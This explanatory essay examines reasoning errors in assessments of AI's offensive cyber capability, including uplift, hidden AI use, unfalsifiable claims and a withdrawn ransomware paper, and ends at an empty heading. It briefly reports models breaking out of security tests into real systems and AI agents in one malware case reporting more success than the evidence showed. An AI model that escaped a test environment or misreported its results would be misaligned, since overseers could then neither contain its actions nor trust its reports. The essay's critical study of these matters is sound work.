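# Reasoning Errors in Assessments of AI's Offensive Capability

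## What AI threat assessments claim and who writes them

An AI threat assessment is a document about what artificial intelligence lets attackers do and what their targets should do about it. Security companies, AI laboratories, think tanks and government agencies publish them. Few go through peer review, so they belong to the grey literature, meaning reports that organisations publish themselves. Most deal with cyberattacks. They try to judge offensive capability, which is what an AI system can do, or help a person do, towards an attack.

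That capability grew fast in 2025 and 2026, and authors have both overestimated and underestimated it. Some have treated a laboratory result as though criminals were already using it, while others have dismissed an ability that a newer model had a few months later. The same few reasoning errors cause both mistakes, and a reader can spot most of them without knowing much about computers.

### Who writes them, and what only they can see

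Security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft sell software that monitors their customers' machines and networks. The activity records it collects, known as telemetry, let a vendor see attacks that almost nobody else can. A vendor can also use telemetry to calculate figures such as breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another machine or to higher privileges. The vendor chooses what to publish. Sometimes it includes indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as a file hash (a kind of fingerprint) or a server address, and other defenders can use these to check their own systems for the same attack. If it publishes none, outsiders have to trust its account. Vendors also sell defenses against the attacks they report, which is a reason to read their numbers with care but doesn't prove that the numbers are wrong. Telemetry also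 covers only the vendor's customers, who may not resemble everybody else.

AI laboratories hold records of what people ask their models to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was able to disclose an espionage campaign in November 2025, and estimate how much of the work the AI had done, because the attackers had used its models. But laboratories' records don't cover all AI use by attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review with contributions from more than 100 experts, points out that attackers can take their AI use entirely offline with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Laboratories also have mixed interests, because a disclosure advertises both the company's vigilance and the power of its product.

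Think tanks mostly have no attack data of their own. They seek to influence policy, and they collect other people's findings for readers in government. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) brief by Jiwon Lim, cites CrowdStrike's figure of an 89 percent rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" from 2024 to 2025. Lim usefully adds that most of these attacks relied on existing methods. But "AI-enabled" describes the attackers, so the figure doesn't show what part AI played in any one attack.

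Government agencies can use information that is not public. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, says in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, its assessment of the threat up to 2028, that it combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. Readers cannot inspect the classified part. The NCSC also openly wants organisations to spend more on security. *Cyber chief* (2026), its press release about attacks on critical infrastructure, calls for urgent investment in resilience. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, has special access to leading models and can test them with their safeguards switched off.

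Outsiders therefore have little they can cross-check. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported attacks in which someone states or credibly suspects AI use, contained 289 cases by 17 November 2026. It listed only one independent publisher for each of 201 cases.

### How the claims reach people who decide

In 2025 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense as a result. It had made a similar forecast in January 2024. "Almost certainly" comes from a fixed scale on which each phrase stands for a range of probabilities. When the minister Pat McFadden presented the 2025 assessment at the agency's conference, Tech Monitor quoted him as saying, with no mention of probability, that it "shows AI is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks.

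Test results reach agencies and the press even faster. AISI published its hardest network test on 1 December 2026, and the NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The next day the press reported the agency's advice that organisations must reassess their resilience, as in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Laboratories also act on such findings. In August OpenAI delayed the release of its model Astra after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities, and within days it offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of an older model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). An assessment that overstates or understates AI's capability can therefore do considerable harm.

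### Five claims in one sentence

The sentence "AI is making cyberattacks worse" can mean any of five things:

1. Capability: a model can do a step of an attack.
2. Uplift: the model helps a person do that step better than the tools otherwise available.
3. Use: real attackers work with it.
4. Success: their attacks succeed more often because of it.
5. Total harm: victims as a whole lose more than they would have lost without AI.

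Each claim needs its own evidence. A phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving something away, shows why.

Any such example needs a threat model. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) defines this as a description of the attackers, their capabilities and their objective. Here it should also include the steps they take and the defences they meet. Suppose a small gang wants money from a company that filters its email and asks staff for a second proof of identity at login. The gang picks the company, finds the name of someone in accounts, writes an email with a link to a fake login page, gets it past the filter, captures the password, gets round the second check, redirects a payment and moves the money before the bank notices. This sequence is called the attack chain, and writing the email is one step in it.

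Capability is easy to demonstrate because someone can simply ask a chatbot for the email and read the answer. A successful result is a proof of concept, meaning that it shows a technique can work but does not involve an attack on a real victim. A failure is weaker evidence. The model may have refused because of its safeguards, or the testers may have put too little into elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and computing budget used to draw out what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outsiders got stronger hacking performance from some models than testing before release had found.

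Measuring uplift requires a comparison, because the gang could have used an old template, a translation program or a fluent accomplice instead. An uplift study compares people who have the AI system with people who have only a baseline such as internet access. The result depends on the people studied. A chatbot that writes perfect English may greatly help a fraudster who knows no English, but it adds little for one who already writes it perfectly. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that targets are 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditionally crafted ones. This comparison is useful, but the brief does not give the number of emails or explain who wrote the traditional ones and how hard they tried. Clicking on an email also does not necessarily mean giving up a password.

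Evidence about whether criminals use AI has to come from criminals. CSIS reports that leaked internal chats of the ransomware group Black Basta show members routinely discussing ChatGPT as a way to draft phishing messages. The chats are good evidence that a serious gang used the tool, but they don't show whether it gained anything beyond saving a little time.

To show that attacks succeed more often with AI, someone would have to count attempts and successes, with and without it, against similar targets. Few people can, because the owner of a mail filter sees the messages it stops, while the victim sees the one that got through. More clicks also don't guarantee more break-ins. If a company's second login check defeats the fake page, no accounts are stolen whether there are twenty clicks or ninety.

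Total harm is the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the average loss. Suppose a phishing gang used to send 10,000 emails and fool one recipient in 1,000, which makes ten victims. With AI it sends 100,000 sloppier emails and fools one in 2,000, which makes fifty. So a study that found AI-written emails no better than human ones, or even worse, would not show that AI phishing is harmless. Conversely, the emails may improve while total losses stay flat, because defenders improve their filters or because the gang can only launder so much money in a month. Policymakers usually want to know the marginal risk, which is the harm AI adds beyond what existing tools and services already make possible. None of the evidence about clicks or chat logs measures it.

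### Why trends are so hard to pin on AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) finds strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI, but calls it uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. According to the report, most of what is known about attackers' adoption of AI comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely let an analyst say with confidence what caused a trend. An increase in recorded attacks might be due to more use of AI, better detection, or something unrelated.

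The report is not always that cautious. In one passage it says that AI is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty about scale a few pages earlier. A table of trends between 2024 and 2025 has a row for phishing and deepfakes, with a source that puts the rise in identity-based attacks at 32 percent in the first half of 2025. The report judges AI "very likely" to have contributed, because the work is clearly within AI's abilities and several sources report attackers using it. In the terms of the list above, it infers an effect on the trend from capability and use. This seems fair as a judgement of plausibility, but it doesn't establish how much of the 32 percent AI accounts for, so a reader who quotes the row as a measurement has misread it. For data and credential theft, where some of the reported rises were much steeper,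 the report judges AI's contribution limited and probably secondary to other factors.

Bengio and colleagues note that a benchmark can overstate a model's ability if the model saw the questions in training, and can understate it if the testers failed to elicit it.

### What AI could do by December 2026

When the safety report came out in February 2026, nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. The report attributed this to models running irrelevant commands, losing track of what they were doing and failing to recover from simple errors. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which found and exploited zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in every major operating system and web browser. After that announcement, CSIS still called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational".

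That judgement was out of date before the end of the year. That summer, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke out of security tests and into real systems, mostly by simple methods such as logging in with exposed passwords (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). In November, Google's threat intelligence group described what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers whose tools were fast and left noisy traces (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). The same month, Switzerland confirmed the first five attacks there that used AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026).

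In a test on 1 December, AISI ran AI models against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls than its earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also lists what made the task easier than a real break-in: the safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges in a set involving real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol,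 and none in the top "Elite" class.

AI can now break into a network by itself. But Zero Energy does not prove that the public version of a model can fully compromise a defended company for $50, because the institute did not test that.

Statistics on real attacks can seem contradictory because they bear on different claims. On 3 November, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that officials pointed to surging discoveries of software flaws, while experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, none of which used new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both reports can be true, since attackers may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, which would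 increase AI use without increasing the total. The total may also have begun to rise before the counts reflected it. The *AI Hacking Incidents* list shows 80 reported cases in 2025 and 177 in 2026 by mid-November. Of the 289 cases since 2023, AI ran the attack on its own in 25 and assisted a human in 197. The list includes a warning that it counts what people noticed and wrote up, which is different from what happened.

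### Errors that recur

Eight errors recur when authors move from one of the five claims to another. They also appear outside vendor reports. The business school MIT Sloan, for example, withdrew a working paper on AI and ransomware. The examples below are invented, and all concern the phishing email.

| Error | What goes wrong | With the phishing email |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denominator | The author divides a count by the wrong total, or by none | A vendor finds that AI wrote most of the emails its filter caught, and reports this as the share of all phishing |
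| Label passed from group to incident | One known use of AI turns everything a gang does into an "AI attack" | A gang drafted one email with a chatbot, and an analyst counts all its break-ins that year |
| Demonstration taken for deployment | The author treats a proof of concept as current criminal practice | Researchers build a program that writes and sends phishing emails, and a brief warns that gangs are running it |
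| Missing comparison | Nobody checks how well attackers do without AI | One employee in ten clicks on the AI-written email, and nobody sends a human-written one |
| Irrefutable claim | The author reads every possible observation as support | More AI phishing in the records proves the threat, and less proves that the emails escape detection |
| Ignored costs | The author prices one step and forgets the rest, or overlooks what a fall in price makes worthwhile | A million emails cost almost nothing to write, but the gang still has to launder the money; or a sceptic forgets that cheap emails make small firms worth attacking |
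| Defence that does not fit | The recommended measure does not stop the attack described | A report on stolen passwords recommends software that spots AI-written text, when a login that resists fake pages would stop human-written emails as well |
| Stale evidence | The author judges today's models by tests or cases from older ones | A sceptic cites the clumsy emails of a 2023 chatbot as proof that AI phishing is easy to spot |

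## Claims that no observation could refute

Some claims about attackers are consistent with any outcome, so no evidence could correct them if they are wrong. Computer security had this problem long before AI. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, traced it to an asymmetry in what people can observe. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because that claim covers the future, and a thief could still empty an account that has been safe for ten years.

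### Why security advice only accumulates

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, starts with predictions that have no deadline. If someone predicts that a thief will guess a six-character password but doesn't say when, a single theft would confirm the prediction, but no number of years without one could refute it. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but even that doesn't refute the prediction, because a thief could still guess the password next year.

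The same gap makes some security advice impossible to refute. One example is the rule that a password must have at least eight characters to be secure. Refuting it would require a shorter password that is secure, but nobody can observe that any password is secure. The same reasoning applies to any defence that someone declares necessary for security.

By contrast, an observation can refute a claim that a defence is enough. If an expert says that random passwords of more than 40 characters withstand guessing, one correct guess proves the expert wrong. The same observations seem to support the stronger claim that the defence is necessary, but none could refute it, so an author can move from the first claim to the second without risk of being proved wrong.

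As a result, any new attack, real or imagined, is a reason to add a defence, but no observation is a reason to drop one. Rules can accumulate until nobody can follow them. For example, a user with a separate random password of moderate strength for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 decimal places of pi. Nobody can rank the rules by importance either. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed greatly over which advice to ordinary users mattered most.

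The claim that a measure "improves" security is not much easier to refute than the claim that it is necessary. Suppose people who follow the advice fare no better than people who ignore it. Supporters can reply that the measure, like a lifeboat, makes no difference until disaster strikes, or that attackers have found an easier way in for now. They can also reply that the attack hits one user in a million each year, so a study would have to follow millions of people for several years to detect a benefit. Any of these replies may be correct. Herley proposes stating beforehand the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. Those conditions must be firm. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because a supporter can always say that the attackers so far lacked motivation.

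In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley put the test more simply, as describing the evidence that would convince you that you are wrong. Herley didn't conclude that untestable advice is worthless. Some of it may work well, but the people who give it get no feedback, and those who gave password advice took decades to notice their mistakes.

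### From defences to attackers

Much of this also applies to claims about what attackers can do with AI. Herley points out that even a mathematical proof of security starts from assumptions about the attacker. A successful attack will expose a wrong assumption that attackers cannot do something, but no observation will expose a wrong assumption that they can, because attackers who never do it may have had no need to.

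Underestimates of AI's offensive capability are easier to refute than overestimates. Anyone who concluded in February 2026 that AI agents could not run an attack by themselves was contradicted in November, when Google described such an attack. An author who claimed that the chatbots of 2023 could do this might never have seen the claim refuted, because better elicitation might have changed the result of any failed test.

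The argument stops applying once a claim names the model, the task and the budget. A claim that a certain model breaks into a certain test network in half of its attempts is easy to check. A model with that success rate would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing ten times in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in AISI's December test are likewise evidence against high estimates of its success rate on that network with those tools, but not against the possibility that someone with better tools could get further.

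Claims about the past can also be refuted in principle. Nobody can observe whether a system will withstand every future attack, but the number of last year's attacks that used AI is definite, even if nobody has the records to determine it. Better records would help test a claim about that number, but they would not help test the password rule.

A government may still sensibly prepare for an attack that it has no way to test for. But it has to justify the expense as a precaution, and it can't cite the absence of such attacks as evidence that they are coming.

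### The arithmetic of hidden AI use

Call *p* the share of attacks in which the attackers used AI, and *d* the fraction of that use which leaves a trace that investigators notice. The share they observe is then *p* × *d*. Suppose they observe 3 percent, which happens to match a figure from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Very different worlds would produce that number:

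| Observed share | Fraction of AI use that shows (*d*) | True share (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 3% |
| 3% | 0.1 | 30% |
| 3% | 0.03 | 100% |

Without a limit on *d*, the observation rules out only a true share below 3 percent. Anyone who says that the true share is 3 percent or 30 percent is making a claim about *d*, whether or not they realise it.

Even the floor of 3 percent assumes that investigators never mistake an ordinary attack for an AI attack. If they do so for a share *f* of ordinary attacks, the observed share becomes *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*. For example, if there were no AI attacks, but investigators mistook tidy comments in a program for a chatbot's work in 3 percent of ordinary attacks, they would still report an AI share of 3 percent.

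The fraction *d* also differs between uses of AI. A phishing email written by a chatbot may look like any other email, while malware that contacts a model during the attack sends traffic that a defender can spot. Suppose that in 300 of 1,000 attacks, the attackers used AI only to write something, and investigators detect this in 2 percent of them, or 6 attacks. In another 30, the malware contacted a model, and investigators detect this in 80 percent, or 24 attacks. They would therefore find AI use in 30 attacks, or 3 percent of the total, when the true share is 33 percent. They would also misjudge how attackers use AI, because malware that contacts a model makes up 80 percent of the cases they find but 9 percent of all cases.

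A change in the observed share may likewise result only from a change in *d*. For instance, the share could fall because attackers switched to models that run on their own computers.

### What Sophos can and cannot know

*AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by the security vendor Sophos, draws on observations from more than 625,000 customer organisations. It describes the true prevalence of AI-assisted attacks as "likely higher than any vendor can directly evidence". In the notation above, and leaving false alarms aside, this means that *p* is greater than *p* × *d*. That is true whenever some attackers use AI and some of their use goes undetected, so the claim is almost certainly right.

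The statement also contains almost no information about what share of attacks use AI. It is consistent with a true share of 4 percent or 90 percent, and it would still hold if Sophos found twice or half as many AI attacks next year. Sophos gives no figure for the true share, so readers who conclude that most attacks now use AI are making their own estimate.

The reason behind the statement is sound, though. In May 2026 Sophos found a device inside a customer's network on which about a dozen AI agents were writing malware and testing it against security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules, and Sophos judged that they had cut weeks of work to days. The attacker later deployed ransomware and stole data. Yet Sophos found no sign of AI in the malware, so a victim's investigators would have seen ordinary malicious code. Sophos learned about the agents only because the attacker had run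 them on a machine that it could examine. For this kind of use, *d* may be very low.

Such machines are one way to put a limit on *d*. Suppose police seize attackers' computers and find that AI helped with 20 attacks, and that investigators who had only the victims' networks to go on had noticed AI in 2 of them. The best estimate of *d* is then 0.1, and a vendor's 3 percent implies a true share of 30 percent. But with only 20 cases, the usual 95 percent interval for *d* runs from about 0.01 to 0.32, so the true share could be anything above 9 percent. If investigators had noticed AI in 20 of 200 such attacks, the interval would put the true share between about 20 and 48 percent. These ranges ignore any error in the 3 percent itself. They also assume that gangs who lose their computers to the police resemble other gangs, which is doubtful, because careless gangs probably leave more traces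 everywhere. If so, *d* for attackers in general is lower than the estimate, and the true share is higher.

AI companies' logs provide another check. A company that catches attackers on its service can list their victims, and the victims' investigators can say in how many cases they had suspected AI. This misses attackers who use a model offline. Leaked chats can cover these attackers too, since gang members discuss both online and offline tools with one another. Sophos notes that chats from the ransomware group The Gentlemen confirmed that its members used AI for tasks such as writing scripts. But a leak covers one gang, and members may not mention every use. To estimate *d*, someone would have to match the chats to particular attacks and check what the victims' investigators saw.

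Sophos publishes no such estimate. The attacker's records also need careful reading. In notes from the May case, the agents reported near-universal success against the security products, but Sophos' analysts found that the evidence did not fully support this.

### Supermarket refrigerators and four habits of rhetoric

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers spoiled food at hundreds of French supermarkets by remotely triggering the refrigerators' defrost function, according to Martin (2026) in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*. Eleven days later, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote in a post about AI agents and banks that the attack "may have been facilitated by agents".

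Sean Lawson has studied stories of technological doom in the American debate on cybersecurity, and in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (2026) he criticizes the post for using four of their tactics. *Conflation* merges different threats into one large one. Marcus' list included bank accounts, attacks in Japan and deepfakes, and Lawson objects that such a vaguely defined threat is hard to respond to. *Strategic ambiguity* leaves the reader to fill in what the author has not established, either by hinting at vague consequences or, as with the refrigerators, by giving a concrete event an uncertain cause. *Appropriation* uses the fear caused by one kind of event to warn about another. *Determinism* presents a possible future as certain.

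Claims that rely on strategic ambiguity or determinism have Herley's problem, since no observation could refute them. No inspection of a refrigerator could refute "may have been facilitated", and a prediction without a date can never be shown to be false. Conflation protects a claim differently, because if one item on the list turns out to have nothing to do with AI, the author can still point to the rest.

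Lawson found little support for the hint. The Wikipedia page Marcus linked to didn't mention AI agents, and Politico had reported that experts thought the hackers most likely used traditional methods on devices needlessly exposed to the internet. Lawson also criticises an Associated Press story. It correctly stated that nobody yet knew whether AI was involved, and then quoted a computer scientist, Varun Chandrasekaran, on the increase in attacks that people should expect from AI. He also raised the possibility that an AI laboratory's experiment had caused the damage.

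On 9 November the French government blamed the attacks on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026) puts the damage at about 700 sites and at least 15 fires. According to Martin (2026), in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, the evidence for the accusation includes Farsi text and tools, and infrastructure previously used to scout other industrial equipment. This evidence concerns who carried out the attacks, and neither Martin's account nor AsiaOne's *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026), a Reuters story, reports any role for AI.

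Security companies have looked at how the attackers got in. DomainTools' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) calls the method "Trivial" because the controllers were reachable from the internet, many had default passwords and settings, and the intruders could do the damage with the controllers' own commands. Sekoia's *The Cold Chain on Fire* puts more weight on missing software updates. Either weakness would have let in a competent person without AI. CERT-FR reports that Shahid Kaveh had claimed responsibility for a campaign against industrial controllers in November 2023, and for another in March and April 2026 that reached Israeli refrigeration equipment. If CERT-FR is right that the same unit carried out the October attack, that attack was similar to its earlier ones.

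The attribution is less settled than the method. DomainTools found no independent verification of the French evidence. Two pro-Russian groups claimed responsibility for the supermarket attacks, and Romania's cybersecurity director didn't suspect a state. Martin adds that the French report leaves out a second wave of attacks in early November, which hit at least 11 countries.

None of this rules out a role for AI. The attackers could have asked a chatbot to help them find exposed controllers, and the refrigerators would hold no trace of it. Marcus' claim that AI "may" have been involved has therefore not been refuted, but it deserves little weight because the known facts can be explained without AI. Chandrasekaran's suggestion of a laboratory accident was bolder and more useful because it was specific enough for later evidence to count against it, as the French findings do.

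A weak argument can still have a true conclusion. The refrigerators were poor evidence for Marcus's warning about attacks by AI agents, but he was right to give it. Google and the Swiss authorities both reported such attacks within a few weeks of Lawson's essay.

### The attack that is never real enough

Sceptics avoid refutation in their own way, by leaving a key term undefined. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, recall the claim that "no true scotsman" puts sugar in his porridge. Because nobody has said what "true" means, a defender of the claim can count every Scot who takes his porridge plain as support and dismiss any who adds sugar as not a true Scot.

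"There has been no real AI attack yet" can become impossible to refute in the same way, if the meaning of "real" changes after each counterexample. Imagine a sceptic who hears about LameHug, malware that requested commands from an AI model to suit each machine it had infected. The sceptic replies that a program looking up its next command is still only a program, and that in a real AI attack the AI would run the operation. Anthropic then discloses a campaign in which its model did much of an espionage group's work against about thirty targets. The sceptic replies that people chose the targets, and that a real attack must be fully autonomous. When Google reports a fully automated attack, the sceptic objects that it left noisy traces. After the Swiss cases, in which AI agents breached critical infrastructure, the sceptic says a real AI attack has to use a new kind of weakness.

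These distinctions matter, because whether people chose the targets affects how many attacks a gang can run at once, and noisy attacks are easier to stop. But the sceptic is wrong to draw each line after seeing the case and never admit that the previous claim has failed. The sceptic could reasonably reply, "I said that no AI would run an attack by itself, and I was wrong, but I still doubt that it can do so quietly."

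Careful authors also use vague qualifiers. Sophos describes fully autonomous AI intrusions as "unconfirmed at scale". Google's case doesn't contradict that, and ten more wouldn't either, unless someone specifies how many attacks count as "at scale". Sophos also cites a finding by the security company Recorded Future that there were no confirmed examples of "truly embedded" AI malware. This finding can be tested because the term is defined as malware that runs its own model on the victim's machine, so one confirmed sample would refute it.

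### Two claims that could fail

An alarmed author might write that AI is behind a huge share of ransomware attacks and that most of it stays hidden. A testable version would be that in 2027 AI will write code or choose commands in at least 30 percent of ransomware attacks. At the end of 2028, researchers could count how many such cases there were among the first 50 attacks of 2027 for which investigators obtained the attackers' own computers or complete chats. These records would avoid most of the trouble with *d*, although gangs that get caught may be unusual.

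If the true share in such cases were 30 percent, about 15 of the 50 attacks would involve AI, and chance would produce eight or fewer only about 2 percent of the time. So the author can agree beforehand that a count of eight or fewer would refute the claim. If investigators obtain records for only 20 attacks, the claim remains untested, and the author can't count the shortage as support.

The dismissive counterpart is the claim that AI agents are no threat to a properly defended company. A sceptic could instead predict that during 2027 no AI agent acting without human direction after launch will break into an organisation with more than 1,000 employees and a round-the-clock security team and steal data or encrypt files there. If the sceptic attached a probability to this prediction, others could score it.

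The sceptic also has to decide in advance what proof to accept, because hidden AI use protects this claim from refutation too. An agent that leaves no trace will never be counted. A reasonable standard would be logs of the agent's actions that both the victim's investigators and an outside body have examined. One such case by 31 December 2027 would refute the prediction, even if the attack was noisy and exploited an old flaw.

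## Statistics from incidents, malware samples and banned accounts

In 2025 several outlets repeated a count that put AI behind about 80 percent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files or steal data and demand payment. The figure came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), published that April. Two of its four authors were from the cybersecurity group at MIT Sloan and two were from Safe Security, a company that sells security software. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper later that year, but unlike most threat reports, it includes tables with every number needed to recompute the figure.

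### Eight gangs out of ten

Siegel and colleagues reported 2,811 ransomware events and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83 percent, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". One table lists eight such gangs with their events: LockBit 815, RansomHub 548, Akira 314, ALPHV 189, BlackBasta 155, Cactus 93, DragonForce 84 and FunkSec 74. These add up to 2,272. A later table covers ten gangs, and its column for 2024 adds up to 2,811. It has the same eight gangs plus Play, with 340 events, and Medusa, with 199. (The two tables swap the figures for ALPHV and BlackBasta, which leaves the total unchanged.)

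The 2,811 events were therefore the work of ten gangs that the authors had selected, and eight of the ten accounted for 80.83 percent. That share depends heavily on which untagged gangs are in the table. Without Play it would be 92 percent, and without Medusa as well it would be 100 percent, with no new information about any attack. The table's title labels all ten gangs "AI Associated", which would also make the share 100 percent.

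The true number of ransomware attacks in 2024 was certainly higher than 2,811. AI Spectrum India's *The LLM effect* (2026) reports roughly 4,900 disclosed incidents that year. Even if every attack by the eight gangs used AI, those attacks would make up about 46 percent of that total.

The paper doesn't calculate a share for 2023, but the same table contains the figures needed. The ten gangs had 2,751 events that year, and the eight tagged ones had 2,262 of these, or 82 percent. By the paper's own method, the AI share fell slightly in 2024, although the paper describes a "surge in AI-driven ransomware attacks" that year. The paper is also inconsistent about the period it counted. In places it gives 2,811 as the total for 2023 and 2024 together, but the two columns add up to 5,562.

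### The evidence behind the tags

The numerator has a separate problem. Each of the eight gangs carries a footnote that ought to show it used AI:

| Gang | Events in 2023 | Events in 2024 | Source cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 1,151 | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 117 | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 250 | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 223 | 189 | CISA advisory |
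| ALPHV | 346 | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 102 | 93 | Vendor's post on how it stopped the ransomware |
| DragonForce | 39 | 84 | Vendor's page on an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 34 | 74 | Check Point's research on FunkSec's use of AI |
| Play | 344 | 340 | None (not tagged) |
| Medusa | 145 | 199 | None (not tagged) |

Advisories from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, are the only support for four of the tags, which cover 1,707 events, or three quarters of the numerator. *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper* (2025) quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont's objection that "CISA never said AI anywhere". CISA first issued the LockBit advisory in June 2023 and the ALPHV one that December, so they are a strange basis for a claim about 2024. The Akira source is a forecast for 2025. Only the FunkSec footnote leads to research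 that, judging by its title, is about a gang's use of AI.

If only FunkSec keeps its tag, the share drops from 80.83 percent to 2.6 percent (74 out of 2,811). One could argue for restoring BlackBasta's tag, which would bring the share to 9.4 percent, because the leaked chats mentioned in the CSIS brief show its members discussing ChatGPT. Neither number is an estimate of how many attacks used AI, since a gang without a tag may well have used it even though Siegel and colleagues cited no evidence that it did.

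The figure would be unreliable even if the tags were correct. If all eight gangs used AI, but in only one attack out of ten, about 227 attacks would have involved AI, or 8 percent of the table's total. Many of these gangs also rent their software to affiliates, who choose the victims and carry out the break-ins, so proof that one affiliate used a chatbot is weak evidence that the others did.

The paper also uses the term AI too loosely. It describes the Clop ransomware as AI-driven because Clop targets valuable documents and skips system files, which a programmer can achieve with a list of file types. It claims that LockBit 3.0 uses AI models to decide when to start encrypting, often at night or on holidays, but a program can do this by checking the date and time. It even calls WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that spread in 2017, "AI-powered". Other examples, such as EyeSpy and BlackMamba,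 were proofs of concept by a security company.

Two of the 2023 counts look wrong too. RansomHub appeared in February 2024 and FunkSec late that year, but the table lists 117 and 34 events for them in 2023. An earlier gang called Knight used software closely related to RansomHub's in 2023, so the authors may have merged the two, though they don't mention doing so. FunkSec has no predecessor that would obviously account for 34 attacks. The 80.83 percent isn't calculated from the 2023 counts, but these errors would be a reason to doubt the underlying data, which the authors didn't publish.

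### How the claim travelled

In the body of the paper, the 80.83 percent refers to attacks by "threat actors utilizing AI", but the subtitle reads "80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that gangs were deploying AI agents able to run whole campaigns. According to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, MIT Sloan published a post headed "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". The paper's executive summary had already treated attacks by gangs that use AI as attacks that use AI, so it would be unfair to blame the journalists for the error.

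Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and wrote that it described almost every major ransomware gang as using AI, without any evidence. He said that he monitored many of the gangs and that the description was untrue. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, laughed at the title and then harder at the methodology. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports both reactions. Critics also pointed to Safe Security's commercial interest, since it sells an AI product that it advertises as developed with MIT. That interest explains why people looked harder at the paper, but the reasons to doubt the figure are in the arithmetic and the footnotes.

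MIT Sloan took the paper down and put up a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the team was working quickly on a new version. He said the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare now. The second point is hard to dispute, but the paper had already offered a measurement to two decimal places. As for the first, if the paper's data show any trend, it is a decrease.

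No revised version seems to have followed. In May 2026, an editor's note on Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, the MIT Sloan post that had cited the paper, still described the paper as "being updated". In December 2026, MIT CAMS's *CAMS Research Framework* listed new and recent papers, including work by Siegel from as late as that August, but none on AI's share of ransomware.

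CBS News ran a similar headline in October 2026, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. "Linked" could mean that investigators found AI was used in each of those attacks, or that someone once found that the gang responsible had AI tools. The two readings may differ by a factor of ten or more. Ransomware gangs had far better AI tools by then than in 2024, so a high share is more plausible than it was, but readers still can't tell from the headline which reading the 84% is based on.

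### Falling breakout times and a growing list of names

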